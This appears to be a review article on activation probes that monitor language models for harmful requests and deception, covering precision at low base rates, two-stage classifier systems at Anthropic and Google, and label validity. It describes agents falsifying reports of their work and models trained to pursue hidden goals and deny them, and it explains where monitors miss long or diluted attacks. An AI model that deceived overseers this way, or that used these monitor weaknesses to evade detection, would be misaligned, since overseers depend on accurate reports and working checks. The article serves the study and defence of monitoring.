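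On the three largest models, AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to the full 153,000. Every smaller sample drew equally on all 28 kinds of transcript, so the improvement came from more examples of each kind, not from new kinds.

These are impressive results for probes trained on other material, but nearly half of the steps in the comparison with Haiku were positive. With 73% of positives caught and 1% of negatives flagged, about 98% of the alarms in that test were real. At the same rates, if only one step in 1,000 were positive, 6.8% of the alarms would be real. The researchers also set each threshold on the test's own negative steps, and thresholds often fail to transfer to new data.

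### What laboratories measured in production

Such precision can be acceptable if an alarm triggers a closer look instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the protected model's activations as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

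The system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. For every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 50 (0.05%) for refusal. If those refusal decisions were all correct, fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms were real. The system still needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

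Two stages work best when they make different mistakes. Suppose that the falsification probe at its 2% threshold passes its alarms to a second detector that catches 80% of positives and flags 1% of negatives. If their errors are independent, the ratio of real to false alarms is

(1/999) × (0.568/0.02) × (0.80/0.01) = 2.3

so about 69% of the final alarms are real, although the pair catches only 45% of the positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well. It doesn't show that their errors are independent.

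The company measured the refusal rate, the cost and the resistance to attack. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. The main results do not include the share of refused exchanges that were harmful, so the 0.05% refusal rate is an upper limit on wrongful refusals as a share of traffic, not a measure of precision. In offline tests, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it responds to the subject of a request as well as to harm.

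In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report tests that informed Google's use of probes against cyberattacks. They chose thresholds using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. All the published error rates come from prepared test sets, not from live use.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
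|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The long prompts could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code around one harmful request. Averaging dilutes a brief signal and taking a maximum is sensitive to outliers, and the length of these prompts made both problems worse. An AUROC measured on short prompts would not have revealed either problem. The selected probe, which adds a small neural network and learned token weights, avoided most errors of both kinds.

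The selected probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accept the higher rate because wrongly flagging an occasional security question does less harm than flagging ordinary users. But the security questions are the more informative negatives for testing what the direction means, because they share the topic of an attack but not its purpose.

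### What field observation can show about meaning

Observing projections shows how often they are high and whether high values coincide with a label, but what this means depends on what the label records. In *AgentDecept*, falsification requires a claim that the record contradicts, but not evidence that the agent knew the claim was false, so an agent that misread a tool's output would receive the same label as one that lied. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcript afterwards, rather than from the model that had acted. It may have detected a mismatch between the report and the tool outputs, but it cannot have measured the acting agent's intentions.

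Hollinsworth and colleagues read the acting model's own activations, which removes only the second of these problems. In their agent runs, the judge decided where the unrequested task began, and all later steps counted as positive. These labels therefore can't show whether a probe detects a second task in the conversation, a habit of concealment or a false belief about the user's wishes.

The judge's labelling errors matter more when positives are rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their training labels are wrong, which does little damage in a balanced dataset. If a judge mislabelled the same share of negatives in the field, 100,000 cases with 100 real positives would produce about 740 false positives. Even if the judge found every real positive, 88% of the cases it labelled positive would be errors. A detector that agreed with the judge might then be making the same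 errors.

Reviewing only the flagged cases gives an estimate of precision but doesn't show how many positives the detector missed. To estimate that, reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged cases. If one case in 1,000 is positive, they need to check about 10,000 random cases to find ten positives, so even a large monitoring programme may have too few confirmed positives to compare rival explanations.

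Models with planted goals provide a stronger test of what a direction represents. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was false for one and true for the other, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording cannot explain that result, but other effects of training on the two models' activations might.

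For one of the eight models, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. To support this, they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. The check is reasonable, but it also shows that a probe for belief is hard to refute, because without such a check anyone could explain a missed lie by saying the model had not really been lying.
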